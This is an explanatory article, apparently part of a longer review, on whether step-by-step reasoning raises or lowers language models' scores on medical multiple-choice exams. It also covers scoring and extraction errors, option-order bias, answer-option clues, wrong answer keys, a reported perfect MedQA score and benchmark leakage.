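### Room for improvement

A model that is right 95% of the time cannot gain ten points. To compare models at different levels, it helps to calculate the share of errors that reasoning removes. If a₀ is the accuracy with less reasoning and a₁ the accuracy with more,

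share of errors removed = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀).

| Model and test | Less reasoning | More reasoning | Gain (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B, MMLU | 53.0% | 64.8% | 11.8 | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 72.2% | 82.1% | 9.9 | 36% |
| GPT-5 nano, ophthalmology | 77.3% | 83.1% | 5.8 | 25% |
| GPT-5.2, MRCP | 94.8% | 97.2% | 2.4 | 47% |
| GPT-5, ophthalmology | 95.0% | 96.5% | 1.5 | 31% |

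The largest gain in points is almost eight times the smallest, but the largest share of errors removed is less than twice the smallest. Strong models have few errors left to remove, so their small gains don't show that reasoning has stopped helping them. The shares for the two strongest models are very uncertain, though, because they are based on so few errors. GPT-5's, for example, fell only from 13 to nine.

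The effect is even stronger for the leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only about 12 of the 3,227 text-only questions in the first German examination. If it had made twice as many errors without reasoning, its accuracy would have been only 0.4 points lower.

Early models do not follow this pattern. Chain-of-thought prompting removed 19% of GPT-4's errors on MedQA but only about 1% of Llama 2's, even though Llama 2 made far more errors to begin with.

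Even a strong model with room to improve may not gain accuracy from more reasoning. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), GPT-5 had to diagnose 50 difficult cases from medical images without a list of options. It scored 25% at low and medium reasoning effort and 26% at high effort, while the average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds. A model that misses a finding in the image can't reason from it. The same limit should apply to multiple-choice examination questions that depend on an image.

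### Extra computation

A third explanation is that reasoning gives the model more computation. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to give the answer letter immediately, it can compute only while reading the question and choosing that one token. Each token of reasoning adds another round of computation, which can use the results already written in the text.

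The effort experiments support this explanation, since only effort changed and more of it usually helped. But they can't separate the effect of more computation from that of the reasoning's content, because a model that reasons for longer also considers more facts and options.

Researchers can also use extra computation to generate several answers instead of one longer answer. When Liévin and colleagues took a majority vote over the answers from six InstructGPT prompts, accuracy on MedQA rose to 50.0%, about four points above both the answer-only prompt and the average chain-of-thought prompt. On the other two question sets, the vote scored below the answer-only prompt.

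The amount of reasoning is a poor guide to which of two different models is better. In tests by Warner and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran without built-in reasoning and averaged fewer than 500 tokens per answer, yet it had the fourth-highest win rate of 71 configurations. GLM-4.7 wrote about 2,700 tokens per answer and came sixth. xAI's Grok 4 cost about ten times as much per question as GPT-5.1 and had a slightly lower win rate. Once both models are reasonably good, knowledge and training seem to matter more than the amount of reasoning.

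### Why wrong answers come with longer reasoning

Warner and colleagues also counted the tokens in right and wrong answers, and found that models of every size and from every developer tended to write more when they were wrong. This correlation does not establish that long reasoning causes errors or that shorter reasoning would raise scores.

The difficulty of the questions can produce the same pattern. Suppose that a model answers 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, first at low effort and then at high effort:

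| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per easy question | 200 | 400 |
| Easy questions right (of 80) | 76 | 78 |
| Tokens per hard question | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Hard questions right (of 20) | 8 | 11 |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 89% |
| Average tokens, right answers | 276 | 721 |
| Average tokens, wrong answers | 800 | 2,527 |

More reasoning raised accuracy on both easy and hard questions. At either level of reasoning effort, wrong answers were about three times as long as right ones, but only because most of them were answers to hard questions, on which the model writes more whether or not it answers correctly.

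Both sizes of gpt-oss also wrote more on the questions they got wrong, but did better when Warner and colleagues raised the reasoning effort. The researchers therefore reject the conclusion that more reasoning causes more wrong answers. They suggest that models reason longer when a question is hard or when they lack the information to answer it.

A long output can still lower a score if it reaches the token limit. Warner and colleagues allowed about 32,000 tokens per output, and the model MiroThinker 1.5 30B reached that limit in 13% of its outputs. Such outputs often count as wrong, and because they are also the longest, they widen the gap in length between right and wrong answers.

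To test whether longer reasoning causes errors, researchers have to compare answers to the same question. They can change the effort level, or run the model many times at one level and check whether its longer attempts are wrong more often than its shorter ones. The second method is weaker because a model may write more in an attempt that has already gone wrong.

Longer reasoning sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. One MRCP question asked how a drug disturbs the level of a salt in the blood. Instant chose the correct, well-known mechanism in two of three attempts. Thinking also identified that mechanism, but rejected it as "too trivial", explored alternatives and answered wrongly in two of three attempts. This must be the one question of the seven that favoured Instant. Thinking answered each of the other six correctly at least twice, while Instant did so at most once.

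## When step-by-step answers lower the score

Some researchers have found that chain-of-thought prompting lowers scores by more than chance can explain. Either the model chooses worse answers after reasoning, or the scoring program misreads its longer replies. Two 2026 studies of Google's Gemma and MedGemma models report such losses, but only one gives good evidence that the models chose worse answers.

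### The MedGemma prompt study

In their March 2026 study, Sadanandan and Behzadan tested MedGemma 4B on 4,183 MedMCQA questions. The direct prompt in the table is an instruction to give only the letter, and the minimal prompt contains no instruction.

| Method | Accuracy | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability scoring | 51.8% | 0.013 |
| Direct prompt | 47.6% | 0.137 |
| Minimal prompt | 43.0% | 0.096 |
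| Chain of thought | 41.9% | 0.275 |
| Chain of thought, three worked examples | 40.8% | 0.413 |
| Direct prompt, three worked examples | 35.7% | 0.472 |

Position bias compares each letter's share of the model's answers with its share of the answer key. A value of 0 means the shares are identical.

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered MedGemma's score by 5.7 points. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that the model learned patterns of medical reasoning in training, and that prompting it to think step by step replaces them with less reliable reasoning. In their account, the model finds the right idea early, then considers alternatives and settles on a wrong answer.

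In one example, the model had to choose the drug that treats acute gout. With the direct prompt, it correctly chose B, colchicine. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote that colchicine is effective for acute flares, then discussed its side effects. The recorded answer was A, allopurinol, which the researchers describe as contraindicated during an acute attack.

Other results in the same study fit this account less well. Chain of thought scored only 1.1 points below the minimal prompt, a difference within the margin of error for an unpaired comparison. With three worked examples in the prompt, chain of thought scored 5.1 points higher than the direct prompt, which is hard to explain if reasoning interferes with the model's medical knowledge.

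The researchers also classified 200 of the chains that turned a right answer into a wrong one. They classed 90.7% as verbose (longer than 500 characters) and found contradictory reasoning in 25.6%. But 500 characters is about half of what their 256-token limit allows, and they don't report how many of the chains that led to right answers were verbose. If those were just as long, length would not explain the errors. The contradictions are also ambiguous. When a chain supports colchicine but the recorded answer is allopurinol, the model may have switched answers, or the program may have extracted the wrong letter.

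### Truncated and misread outputs

Sadanandan and Behzadan report that their program found no valid answer in 1.4% of the direct replies and 2.1% of the chains of thought, and that they counted these misses as wrong. If every right answer among them were credited, the loss would still be between 3.6 and 7.1 points, so misses cannot explain the whole loss. Unread right answers in the chains lower the chain-of-thought score and exaggerate the loss, although the researchers say that chains being harder to parse makes their finding more conservative.

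Wrong extractions could matter more than missing ones, but the paper gives no rate for them. The truncated chain about the baby with candidiasis, which the program recorded as A, is probably a wrong extraction. It isn't counted in the 2.1%, which covers only cases where the program found no letter.

The distribution of answers suggests that this happened more than once. Option A is correct for 32.2% of the questions, but the program recorded A for 45.9% of the direct replies and 52.3% of the chains of thought. The recorded answer is also A in all three printed examples of chain-of-thought failures that list the options.

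The reported bias score doubled, from 0.137 to 0.275, but applying the paper's own formula to the published letter shares gives 0.069 and 0.101, an increase of about 50%. Some of the increase may be real, because the model clearly favours A even without reasoning.

By a rough calculation, wrong extractions of A could account for about 2 points of the 5.7-point loss. This assumes that the model's real preference for A was the same with both prompts, so that the additional 6.4 points of A answers were all wrong extractions. If 48% of the intended answers behind them were right, the program failed to credit 3.1 points. If A was the correct answer to a third of the remaining questions, the program also credited 1.1 points by mistake, and the difference is the net loss. Misses could account for up to 2.1 more points. Scoring errors would explain less of the loss if reasoning really pushed the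 model towards A, and more if reasoning weakened that preference.

The most useful missing figure is the number of chains that reached the 256-token limit. Sadanandan and Behzadan have published their code and prompts, so another team could count these chains and repeat the test with a higher limit. That test would also need a different extraction rule, because a program that takes the first valid letter would still record A for any chain that opened with "A)", however long it was.

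The paper's counts of right and wrong answers also disagree with its headline scores. It lists 1,511 questions answered correctly under both prompts, while the headline scores imply about 1,240. Adding the questions answered correctly under only one prompt (750 for one and 512 for the other) gives accuracies of 54.1% and 48.4%, compared with the headline 47.6% and 41.9%. The gap between the prompts is 5.7 points either way, but the discrepancy of 270 right answers per prompt is larger than the net loss of 238 that the study was meant to explain.

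### Do the log-probabilities show hidden knowledge?

Sadanandan and Behzadan take the 51.8% from log-probability scoring as a sign that written answers understate the model's knowledge. They suggest that generating and parsing text lowers the score by 4.2 points. But with the same prompt and a temperature of 0, the two methods should agree whenever the reply begins with an answer letter. Misses affected only 1.4% of direct replies, so much of the gap probably has another cause, such as a difference between the prompts.

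For the larger MedGemma 27B, log-probability scoring gave 64.5% on 1,000 MedMCQA questions. The researchers contrast this with 38.2% for generated answers on PubMedQA, a different test with different answer labels, and conclude that much of the model's knowledge does not appear in its generated answers. A fair comparison would need generated answers to the same MedMCQA questions.

### What the developers measured

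Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) gives a much higher score for the 4B model with a step-by-step prompt, 55.7% on the 4,183 MedMCQA questions, also at temperature 0. Google prompted the model to summarise the available information, reason step by step and end with "Final Answer:" and a letter in brackets.

That is 13.8 points above Sadanandan and Behzadan's chain-of-thought score and 8.1 points above their direct score. The result shows that the model can reason before answering and score far more than 41.9%. Whether reasoning helped is unclear, because the developers give no score for a letter-only prompt.

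Some of the difference may come from tuning the prompt. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the next version of the model, says that prompt changes sometimes significantly affected scores. It also says that the developers chose prompts by hand using training and validation questions, as they had for earlier MedGemma models. The 4,183 questions are MedMCQA's validation set, so the developers may have fitted the prompt partly to the questions they scored, though this seems unlikely to account for 14 points.

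The PubMedQA results also suggest a problem in Sadanandan and Behzadan's procedure. With the full abstract in the prompt, MedGemma 4B scored 45.8%, below the 55.2% it would get by always answering yes. MedGemma's developers, however, reported 73.4% on the 500 test questions, and another team, in a September 2026 study of the same models, got 73.1% on all 1,000 labelled questions with a direct prompt.

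The 5.7-point loss is weak evidence that reasoning harms MedGemma's answers, because it may be largely specific to one combination of prompt, token limit and extraction rule.

### Stronger evidence from the same model family

In the September study, *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (PLOS Digital Health, 2026), Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula tested three sizes of Gemma-3, Google's general model, and two of MedGemma. Their main test was MIRAGE, a collection of 7,663 questions that includes the same 4,183 MedMCQA questions. The models received no supporting text.

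The last column of the table shows a method that forces the model to reason for longer. Whenever the chain of thought is shorter than a minimum length, here about 1,024 tokens, the program sends it back with an instruction to keep reflecting.

| Model | Direct | Chain of thought | Change (points) | Enforced long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 34.6% | 27.7% | −6.9 | 46.2% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 44.1% | 40.2% | −3.9 | 49.1% |
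| MedGemma 4B | 47.2% | 46.6% | −0.6 | 50.6% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 55.3% | 58.4% | +3.1 | 66.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 59.9% | 61.7% | +1.8 | 80.1% |

Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting lowered the scores of the two smallest general models and raised those of both 27B models. Each score has a margin of error of 1.2 points, so MedGemma 4B's small drop could be due to chance.

Scoring errors are a much less likely explanation here. Extraction failed for only 0.5% to 2% of outputs, depending on the model and prompt. Even if every failed output contained a right answer, Gemma-3 1B would still have lost at least 4.9 points and Gemma-3 4B at least 1.9. These minimums are approximate because the failure rates are averages over several datasets.

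Extraction errors are also less of a concern. Many replies gave the text of an option instead of its letter, so Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula had a judge model, Mistral Small 3.1, compare the full answers with the key. A human evaluator checked 200 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 198. The two disagreements went in opposite directions, so they are not evidence that the judge was too strict or lenient. The chains of thought were also short, typically about 100 to 200 words, so an ordinary token limit would seldom have cut them off.

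The 200 verdicts in the check came from a mixture of models and prompts, so the judge may still have made more errors on the smallest model's chains of thought than on other replies. It would have had to make a great many errors to produce a loss of nearly seven points.

The same pattern also appeared on 655 questions from Israeli specialist examinations. Chain of thought lowered Gemma-3 1B's score from 28.4% to 21.5% and Gemma-3 4B's from 35.7% to 34.0%, but raised the scores of both 27B models by more than five percentage points. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so each result is weaker evidence on its own.

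### Why small models might lose

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula think that a model needs a certain size to reason coherently step by step, and that reasoning leads smaller models to replace correct first answers with wrong ones. They put the threshold at about 8 billion parameters, but they tested no models between 4 and 27 billion, so their data are too sparse to support such a precise figure.

Random guessing would score about 27.6% on MIRAGE, which mixes questions with two, three and four options. Gemma-3 1B scored only seven points higher when it answered directly, and with chain-of-thought prompting it scored 27.7%, no better than guessing.

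Small models can evidently benefit from reasoning under some conditions, which complicates the explanation. When forced to reason at length, Gemma-3 1B scored 46.2%, 11.6 points above its direct score, and Gemma-3 4B also beat its direct score. A single short chain may work worse for small models than either a direct answer or long reasoning, because it replaces the first answer without giving the model a chance to correct its mistakes.

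The wording of the prompt may also matter. MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical subjects of MMLU supply 85% of the MIRAGE questions. With the step-by-step prompt in the *MedGemma Technical Report*, Gemma-3 4B got about 50% of that mixture right. If it got all of the remaining 15% wrong, it would still score about 43% on MIRAGE, above the 40.2% that Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula measured with step-by-step answers. If it got a third of them right, it would score about 48%, also above its direct score of 44.1%. The loss they measured for this model looks real, but a different chain-of-thought prompt might remove it.

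The study also casts more doubt on the March result for MedGemma 4B. MedMCQA makes up 55% of MIRAGE. If the model had lost 5.7 points on those questions, it would have needed to gain about 5.5 points on the rest to finish only 0.6 points down overall. A gain that large is unlikely, since chain of thought lowered the model's score by 9.2 points on PubMedQA without the abstracts.

### Long reasoning with the abstract supplied

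Forcing the models to reason at length helped when they had to rely on what they had learned in training. It was less useful on PubMedQA when the prompt included the abstract that answers the question.

| Model | Direct | Best single-chain setting | About 1,024 tokens | Loss from best (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 74.7% | 77.4% (ordinary chain of thought) | 70.1% | 7.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 60.0% | 72.2% (256 tokens) | 61.3% | 10.9 |
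| MedGemma 4B | 73.1% | 76.5% (256 tokens) | 63.8% | 12.7 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 60.3% | 76.0% (128 tokens) | 65.3% | 10.7 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 58.5% | 67.3% (128 tokens) | 59.0% | 8.3 |

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula call this overthinking, which they believe happens when the model finds the right answer in the abstract and then changes it. The losses are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each model's best setting after seeing the scores. Compared with direct answers, the longest reasoning lowered accuracy for the two MedGemma models but raised it slightly for the three general models.

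The researchers also counted how often a right first answer became wrong as the reasoning continued. This happened to 13.2% of MedGemma 4B's right answers on PubMedQA when the model was given the abstract, compared with 1.8% of MedGemma 27B's on MIRAGE without supporting text. Because the models and tests both differ, the higher rate cannot be attributed to the abstract alone.

The instruction to keep reflecting is another possible cause. It tells the model to check its logic and consider diagnoses it may have overlooked, which could lead it to change its answer. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula acknowledge this, but point out that the same instruction raised scores when there was no abstract. On PubMedQA, prolonged reflection might also lead a model to change "yes" or "no" to "maybe", which is the right answer to only 11% of questions. Counting the "maybe" answers at each length would test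 this.

MedGemma 4B gave the strangest results. With the abstract, an ordinary chain of thought lowered its score from 73.1% to 56.2%, but a majority vote over five chains reached 74.3%. The researchers conclude that its errors were erratic and that voting filtered them out. Voting is probably only part of the explanation. If independent chains are right 56.2% of the time on average, a vote among five can reach only about 72%, even when right answers are spread across questions and wrong answers across labels as favourably as possible. The chains in the vote were therefore probably more accurate than the single chain, perhaps because they used a higher temperature (0.7 instead of 0.2).

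### An earlier loss that researchers blamed on extraction

*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 models on questions from African medical schools, and ran many of the models both with and without explanations. Of the 17 models with both scores, 13 did better without explanations. With explanations, GPT-4o's score fell from 85.0% to 82.8%, and Claude 3 Sonnet's fell from 73.3% to 68.9%.

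The researchers attributed the lower scores to their extraction program. Claude 3 Opus, for example, often began its answer with a phrase such as "The most appropriate" and the text of an option, but the program was written to look for "Option B".

The prompt supports their view, because it required the models to choose an option before giving reasons. The explanations therefore came too late to change the answers, so these results are almost no evidence about the effect of reasoning. Asking for an explanation could still have influenced the choice slightly, but it mostly added text that the program could extract the wrong answer from.

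Failed extractions explain some models' losses better than others'. With a longer version of the prompt, the program failed to extract an answer from 162 of Claude 3 Opus's replies, or about 4% to 5%. A similar rate could easily explain that model's two-point loss. The program failed on only 11 of GPT-4o's replies, fewer than 0.5%, so such failures are unlikely to explain its loss of 2.2 points. Wrong extractions might explain it, but Olatunji and colleagues did not count them separately. OpenBioLLM 70B had 153 failures, almost as many as Claude 3 Opus, yet its score rose by 4.2 points with explanations.

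### How to split a measured loss

Researchers who find a loss from chain-of-thought prompting can estimate how much of it comes from the reasoning and how much from scoring errors. Four steps help to separate them:

1. **Save every output and note whether it stopped at the token limit.** If almost none did, truncation cannot explain much.
2. **Score the same outputs again by a second method.** A trained extractor such as xFinder is a good choice. The outputs have not changed, so any change in the loss must come from the scoring.
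3. **Raise the token limit for the outputs that reached it.** At temperature 0, the model should write the same text up to the old limit and then continue. The change in the score shows how much accuracy truncation cost, provided that the extraction rule reads the end of the output.
4. **Read the outputs for questions whose result changed, without seeing the key or the program's answers.** It is important to read gains as well as losses, since a misread output can also earn a point by luck.

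The two scoring methods in the second step can still make the same mistake, for example by returning A when a chain of thought stops while discussing option A.

The counts from the MedGemma prompt study show how the last step would work. Suppose that readers found scoring errors or truncation behind 30% of the lost answers and 10% of the gained ones. These two percentages are invented:

| Recorded result | Questions | Scoring or truncation | Real change |
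|---|---|---|---|
| Right with direct prompt, wrong with chain of thought | 750 | 225 | 525 |
| Wrong with direct prompt, right with chain of thought | 512 | 51 | 461 |
| Net loss | 238 | 174 | 64 |
| Net loss in percentage points | 5.7 | 4.2 | 1.5 |

In this case, reasoning would account for only about a quarter of the measured loss. If the readers checked a random 150 questions from each of the first two rows, the 1.5-point estimate would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so they would have to check more to be confident that reasoning did any harm.

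They would also need to sample the questions whose result did not change. If the model reached the right answer by reasoning but the program misread it, a real gain would be recorded as a question answered wrong under both prompts. The study had 1,410 such questions. If 4% of them hid a gain, those roughly 56 questions would nearly cancel the remaining loss of 64.

If step-by-step answers still score lower after these checks, the drop may depend on the wording of the prompt. MedGemma 4B scored 41.9% with one step-by-step prompt and 55.7% with another, so researchers should try at least two such prompts before concluding that reasoning itself lowers the score.

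## Option order, faulty questions and wrong keys

A score can be misleading even if the program reads every reply correctly. The model may have picked an option because of its position in the list or guessed from the wording of the options. The question may be unanswerable as printed, or the key may list the wrong letter.

### Position bias and flip rate

Position bias is a tendency to choose options by their place in the list and not by their content. The bias scores in the previous section come from a formula that Sadanandan and Behzadan give:

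bias = ¼ Σ |share of the model's answers − share of the key|, summed over A, B, C and D.

With three worked examples in the prompt, MedGemma 4B picked A for 76.0% of the MedMCQA questions, B for 12.0%, C for 7.0% and D for 5.0%. The corresponding shares in the answer key are 32.2%, 25.1%, 21.4% and 21.3%. The paper's formula for bias averages the four gaps, which gives 0.219. The paper reports 0.472 for this prompt, but the highest value the formula can give is about 0.39, for a model that always answers D.

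A low bias doesn't show that the order is irrelevant, because a model that picked letters at random would also have a bias close to 0.

The flip rate measures the effect of order more directly. It is the share of questions on which the model chooses an option with different content when the options are reordered, whether or not the letter changes. In one example, MedGemma correctly chose B, the anterior ethmoidal artery. When shuffling moved that artery to position A, the model chose B again. This counts as a flip because B was now a different artery.

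Sadanandan and Behzadan reordered the options of all 4,183 questions in four ways:

| Reordering | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | |
| Random shuffle | 27.3% | 57.8% |
| Every option moves one place | 20.2% | 72.9% |
| Every option moves two places | 21.9% | 69.7% |
| Only the wrong options change places | 47.6% | 36.1% |

The average flip rate is 59.1%. They conclude that MedGemma's answers often depend more on position than on content.

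The accuracy figures are hard to believe, however. Two of them are well below the 25% expected from blind guessing. Another test in the same paper used four orders of 1,000 questions, and the model averaged 45.1% per order.

The program may have scored the reordered answers against the original letters. Suppose a model is right 45% of the time and spreads its errors evenly across the three wrong options. If every option moves one place, the right option always has a new letter, so right answers are marked wrong. A third of the wrong answers match the old letter and are marked right, which gives an accuracy of about 18%. A random shuffle leaves the right option in place a quarter of the time, which raises the accuracy to 25%. If only the wrong options move, the original key is still correct and accuracy doesn't change. The reported figures follow this pattern closely.

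If the program also compared letters when it counted flips, the 59.1% is wrong too. The paper's breakdown of consistency also suggests an error, because it lists 16.9% of questions as having a different answer in each of five conditions. With four options, at least two of five readable answers must match, and unreadable replies are too rare to explain the figure.

The 1,000-question test is better evidence that order affects this model. Its answers agreed across orders only 70% of the time on average, and a majority vote over the four orders scored 49.0%, about four points higher than the score from a single order.

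### Order effects in the leading models

Warner and colleagues ran almost all of their multiple-choice benchmarks three times, once with the options in their original order and twice with the order shuffled. Scores varied even for the leading models, and generally varied more for small ones.

Some of that variation would occur by chance without any shuffling. To separate the two causes, the researchers compared shuffled runs on the 100 M-ARC questions with the fixed-order runs described earlier. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst runs:

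| Model | Gap with shuffled options (points) | Gap with a fixed order (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2 |

For Grok 4, reordering clearly matters more than chance variation between runs. The other two models' gaps grew by only two or three questions, which is too little to establish an order effect from so few runs.

Warner and colleagues also compared two versions of the Medbullets questions, one with four options and one with a fifth, wrong option added. They reason that a model confident in its answer should lose little accuracy. Larger models lost less than smaller ones, but Grok 4 lost more than the other leading models. Distraction explains only part of the loss, because a fifth option also lowers the chance of a lucky guess from 25% to 20%.

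Researchers who shuffle options first have to check the questions for options such as "both A and B", which refer to other options by letter and become wrong or meaningless when those options move.

### Requiring the right answer in every order

A stricter way to score is to give credit for a question only if the model gets it right in every order tried. If sᵢₖ is the score on question i in order k, and there are K orders, then

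strict accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ (sᵢ₁ × sᵢ₂ × … × sᵢK).

One wrong answer makes the whole product 0.

Suppose that researchers move the options through all four positions. A model that always answers A is right in one of the four orders, so its ordinary accuracy is 25% and its strict accuracy is 0. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest has an ordinary accuracy of 70%. Strict scoring removes almost all the credit for its lucky guesses and gives it about 60.2%, because it guesses correctly in all four orders on only about 1 in 256 of the questions it doesn't know.

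*ReMedQA* (2026), a benchmark made of altered versions of standard medical questions, uses two measures of this kind. ReAcc is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every version. ReCon is the share that it answers consistently, right or wrong. ReCon minus ReAcc is therefore the share of questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Those errors probably reflect missing or mistaken knowledge, whereas answers that change from version to version suggest guessing or sensitivity to the format.

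Factors unrelated to option order also lower strict accuracy. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right on each attempt would get all four attempts right only 81% of the time, even if the options never moved. Strict accuracy also falls as the number of versions, K, grows, so strict scores are comparable only when K is the same. Repeating the test with a fixed order, as Warner and colleagues did for M-ARC, shows how much of the drop comes from ordinary variation.

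### Options as clues

Examiners tend to write the correct option with more care than the wrong ones, so it can end up longer. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) measured this on 839 questions from Spain's January 2026 examinations for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Always picking the longest option scored 34.6%, compared with about 25% for guessing among four options. A program that combined several surface features did no better, at 34.4%.

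After adjustment for other factors, the models were not clearly more likely to be right on questions that could be answered from the surface features (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.04), so there is no clear evidence that they relied on such clues.

*Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models can score without any relevant knowledge. The researchers invented an organ called the Glianorex, then used leading language models to write textbooks about it and multiple-choice questions based on those textbooks, in English and French. The models tested averaged 64% without having seen the textbooks, while physicians who took the test scored 27%, about what guessing would give.

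Griot and colleagues found that models often relied on shallow cues and test-taking strategies, and justified their choices with invented reasoning. Models with extra medical training did better than the models they were built from on the English questions, but not on the French ones. Because the Glianorex is fictional, medical knowledge can't explain the English advantage, which perhaps comes from familiarity with the style of English medical questions.

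The 64% probably overstates how much clues help in a real examination, because language models wrote these questions and other language models may recognise the kind of correct option a model would write.

Another approach is to keep real questions but remove clues to the answer. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, made four structural changes to Polish examination questions to reduce guessing and answer biases. They also added more than 15,000 questions and two new domains. The best of the 21 models they tested, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 28.4 points lower on the harder English version and 31 points lower on the Polish one.

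These losses reflect more than clues, because a change in format can make a question harder even for someone who knows the subject, and the new version may test different abilities. Scores from human candidates on both versions would help to separate the two effects.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a simpler change in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They replaced the right option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. A clinician removed the questions that no longer made sense, leaving 68. All six models did worse on the altered questions, with drops ranging from about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 to about 38 for Llama 3.3 70B.

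In the anaemia question, the change would remove "iron deficiency" and leave folate deficiency, vitamin B12 deficiency and hereditary spherocytosis. A model that works out the diagnosis from the low ferritin should reject all three, while one that looks for the most familiar match will tend to pick one of them. Accuracy could also drop because an option of this kind is seldom correct in ordinary examinations, so a model may have learned to avoid it even when it can work out the diagnosis.

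### Do human candidates use the same clues?

A common reply is that people also take hints from the options. Candidates learn to distrust words like "always", rule out implausible answers and pick the longest option when they have no better idea. If models and people benefited equally, comparing their scores would still be fair, although both scores would overstate knowledge.

The Glianorex test is evidence against the view that models and people benefit equally from the answer options, at least for questions written by language models. The physicians saw the same options and gained almost nothing from them. The Spanish results are more compatible with equal benefit, because anyone can pick the longest option, and doing so worked on questions written for people.

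Ruling out options is also partly a medical skill. A candidate who rejects hereditary spherocytosis because it doesn't lower ferritin knows something useful, even if that knowledge wouldn't have been enough to name the right diagnosis without the options. Rejecting an option because of its length takes no medical knowledge. Tests that change several features of the options at once can't separate these two kinds of elimination.

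### Missing photographs and wrong keys

Some questions are faulty before any model sees them. A question may depend on a photograph that the dataset doesn't include, for example.

Models can still get such questions right. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón tested questions with images both with and without the image. The odds of a right answer were 0.33 times those for other questions when the image was included, and 0.11 times when it wasn't. A model that gets 95% of the other questions right would therefore get about 86% of the image questions right with the image and 68% without it. Its right answers without the image would come from the text, the options or luck.

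For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024) had at least three US physicians review each question in the MedQA test set. They judged 7.4% of the questions unfit for testing. About 3.8% lacked necessary information such as a figure, 2.9% had a wrong key, and 0.7% were ambiguous. Leaving these questions out raised the accuracy of Google's Med-Gemini from 91.1% to 91.8%.

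Those percentages depend on how much agreement the researchers required. They counted a question as faulty only if the reviewers were unanimous. With a majority vote, they would have discarded up to 20.9% of the questions, and Med-Gemini's accuracy would have been 92.9%.

Wrong keys put a ceiling on the score of a model that answers correctly. If a share w of the keys is wrong and a model gives the medically right answer to a share t of all questions, its measured accuracy is roughly

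(1 − w)t + w(1 − t)/3.

The last term is the credit for wrong answers that match a wrong key, assuming that errors are spread evenly over the other three options. With w at 2.9%, a model that was always right would score 97.1%. o1's score of 96.52%, the highest in the Vals AI table, is only slightly lower. If the Vals AI questions have about as many wrong keys as the test set, differences between models near the top may partly reflect how often their answers match those wrong keys.

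### The perfect score on MedQA

*OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, September 2026) reported that OpenEvidence's Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA. The company had earlier announced a separate perfect score on the US licensing examination.

According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly. The standard MedQA test set has 1,273. TechTarget's article gives the scores of three other models as percentages, from which the number of right answers follows:

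| Model | Score | Right answers out of 660 |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin | 100% | 660 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.7% | 658 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 655 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 654 |

Darwin beat Claude Fable 5 by two questions. If the models were equally good, both questions would favour the same model half the time. Darwin's six-question lead over GPT-5.6 Sol would occur by chance about 3% of the time, which is no longer significant after correcting for three comparisons.

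The article doesn't explain how OpenEvidence chose the 660 questions or whether anyone had corrected the answer key. These omissions matter more than the size of Darwin's lead. If the 660 were a random sample of the test set, and 2.9% of the test set's questions had wrong keys, about 19 of the 660 would have wrong keys. A random sample of that size would have about a one in a trillion chance of including none of the roughly 37 questions with wrong keys in the full set.

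Someone may have removed or corrected the faulty questions. A perfect score on the revised set would then be a real achievement, but it would not be comparable with scores on the full test set. Removing questions that reviewers disagree about probably also makes the test easier, since disputed questions tend to be hard.

The other possibility is that the key still contained errors and Darwin matched them. On about 19 questions, it would have given the medically wrong answer that the key lists as right. It could have learned the key from its training data, but it could also have matched the errors without having seen the key. For example, a treatment that was standard when the examiners wrote a question may since have been replaced, and a model trained on many older texts might still choose it. Either way, the last three points of the score would be evidence of agreement with the key rather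 than medical knowledge.

The other models' scores make a cleaned set more plausible. Three models from different companies missed only two to six questions each. If the key had not been corrected, each would have had to repeat most of the key's errors to score that high. That could happen if all three had trained on the same leaked answers, but a corrected key is a simpler explanation. OpenEvidence could settle this by publishing the questions and the key.

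Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* reports that the company describes MedQA as a fully independent benchmark. The company adds that MedQA tests a model working alone, whereas doctors use such tools to support their own judgement, and argues that an answer is good if it helps a physician decide better. Darwin scored 72.8% on MedXpertQA, which has harder questions.

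### Leaked questions

A model may have seen the test questions, and sometimes the answers, during training. MedQA is especially at risk of this because its questions came from freely available websites.

In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski describes OpenEvidence's response to a paper whose test methods the company considered unreliable. OpenEvidence argued that other language models had already seen common benchmark questions and their answers. The same objection applies to any company's MedQA score, including OpenEvidence's, unless the company can show that it kept the questions out of training.

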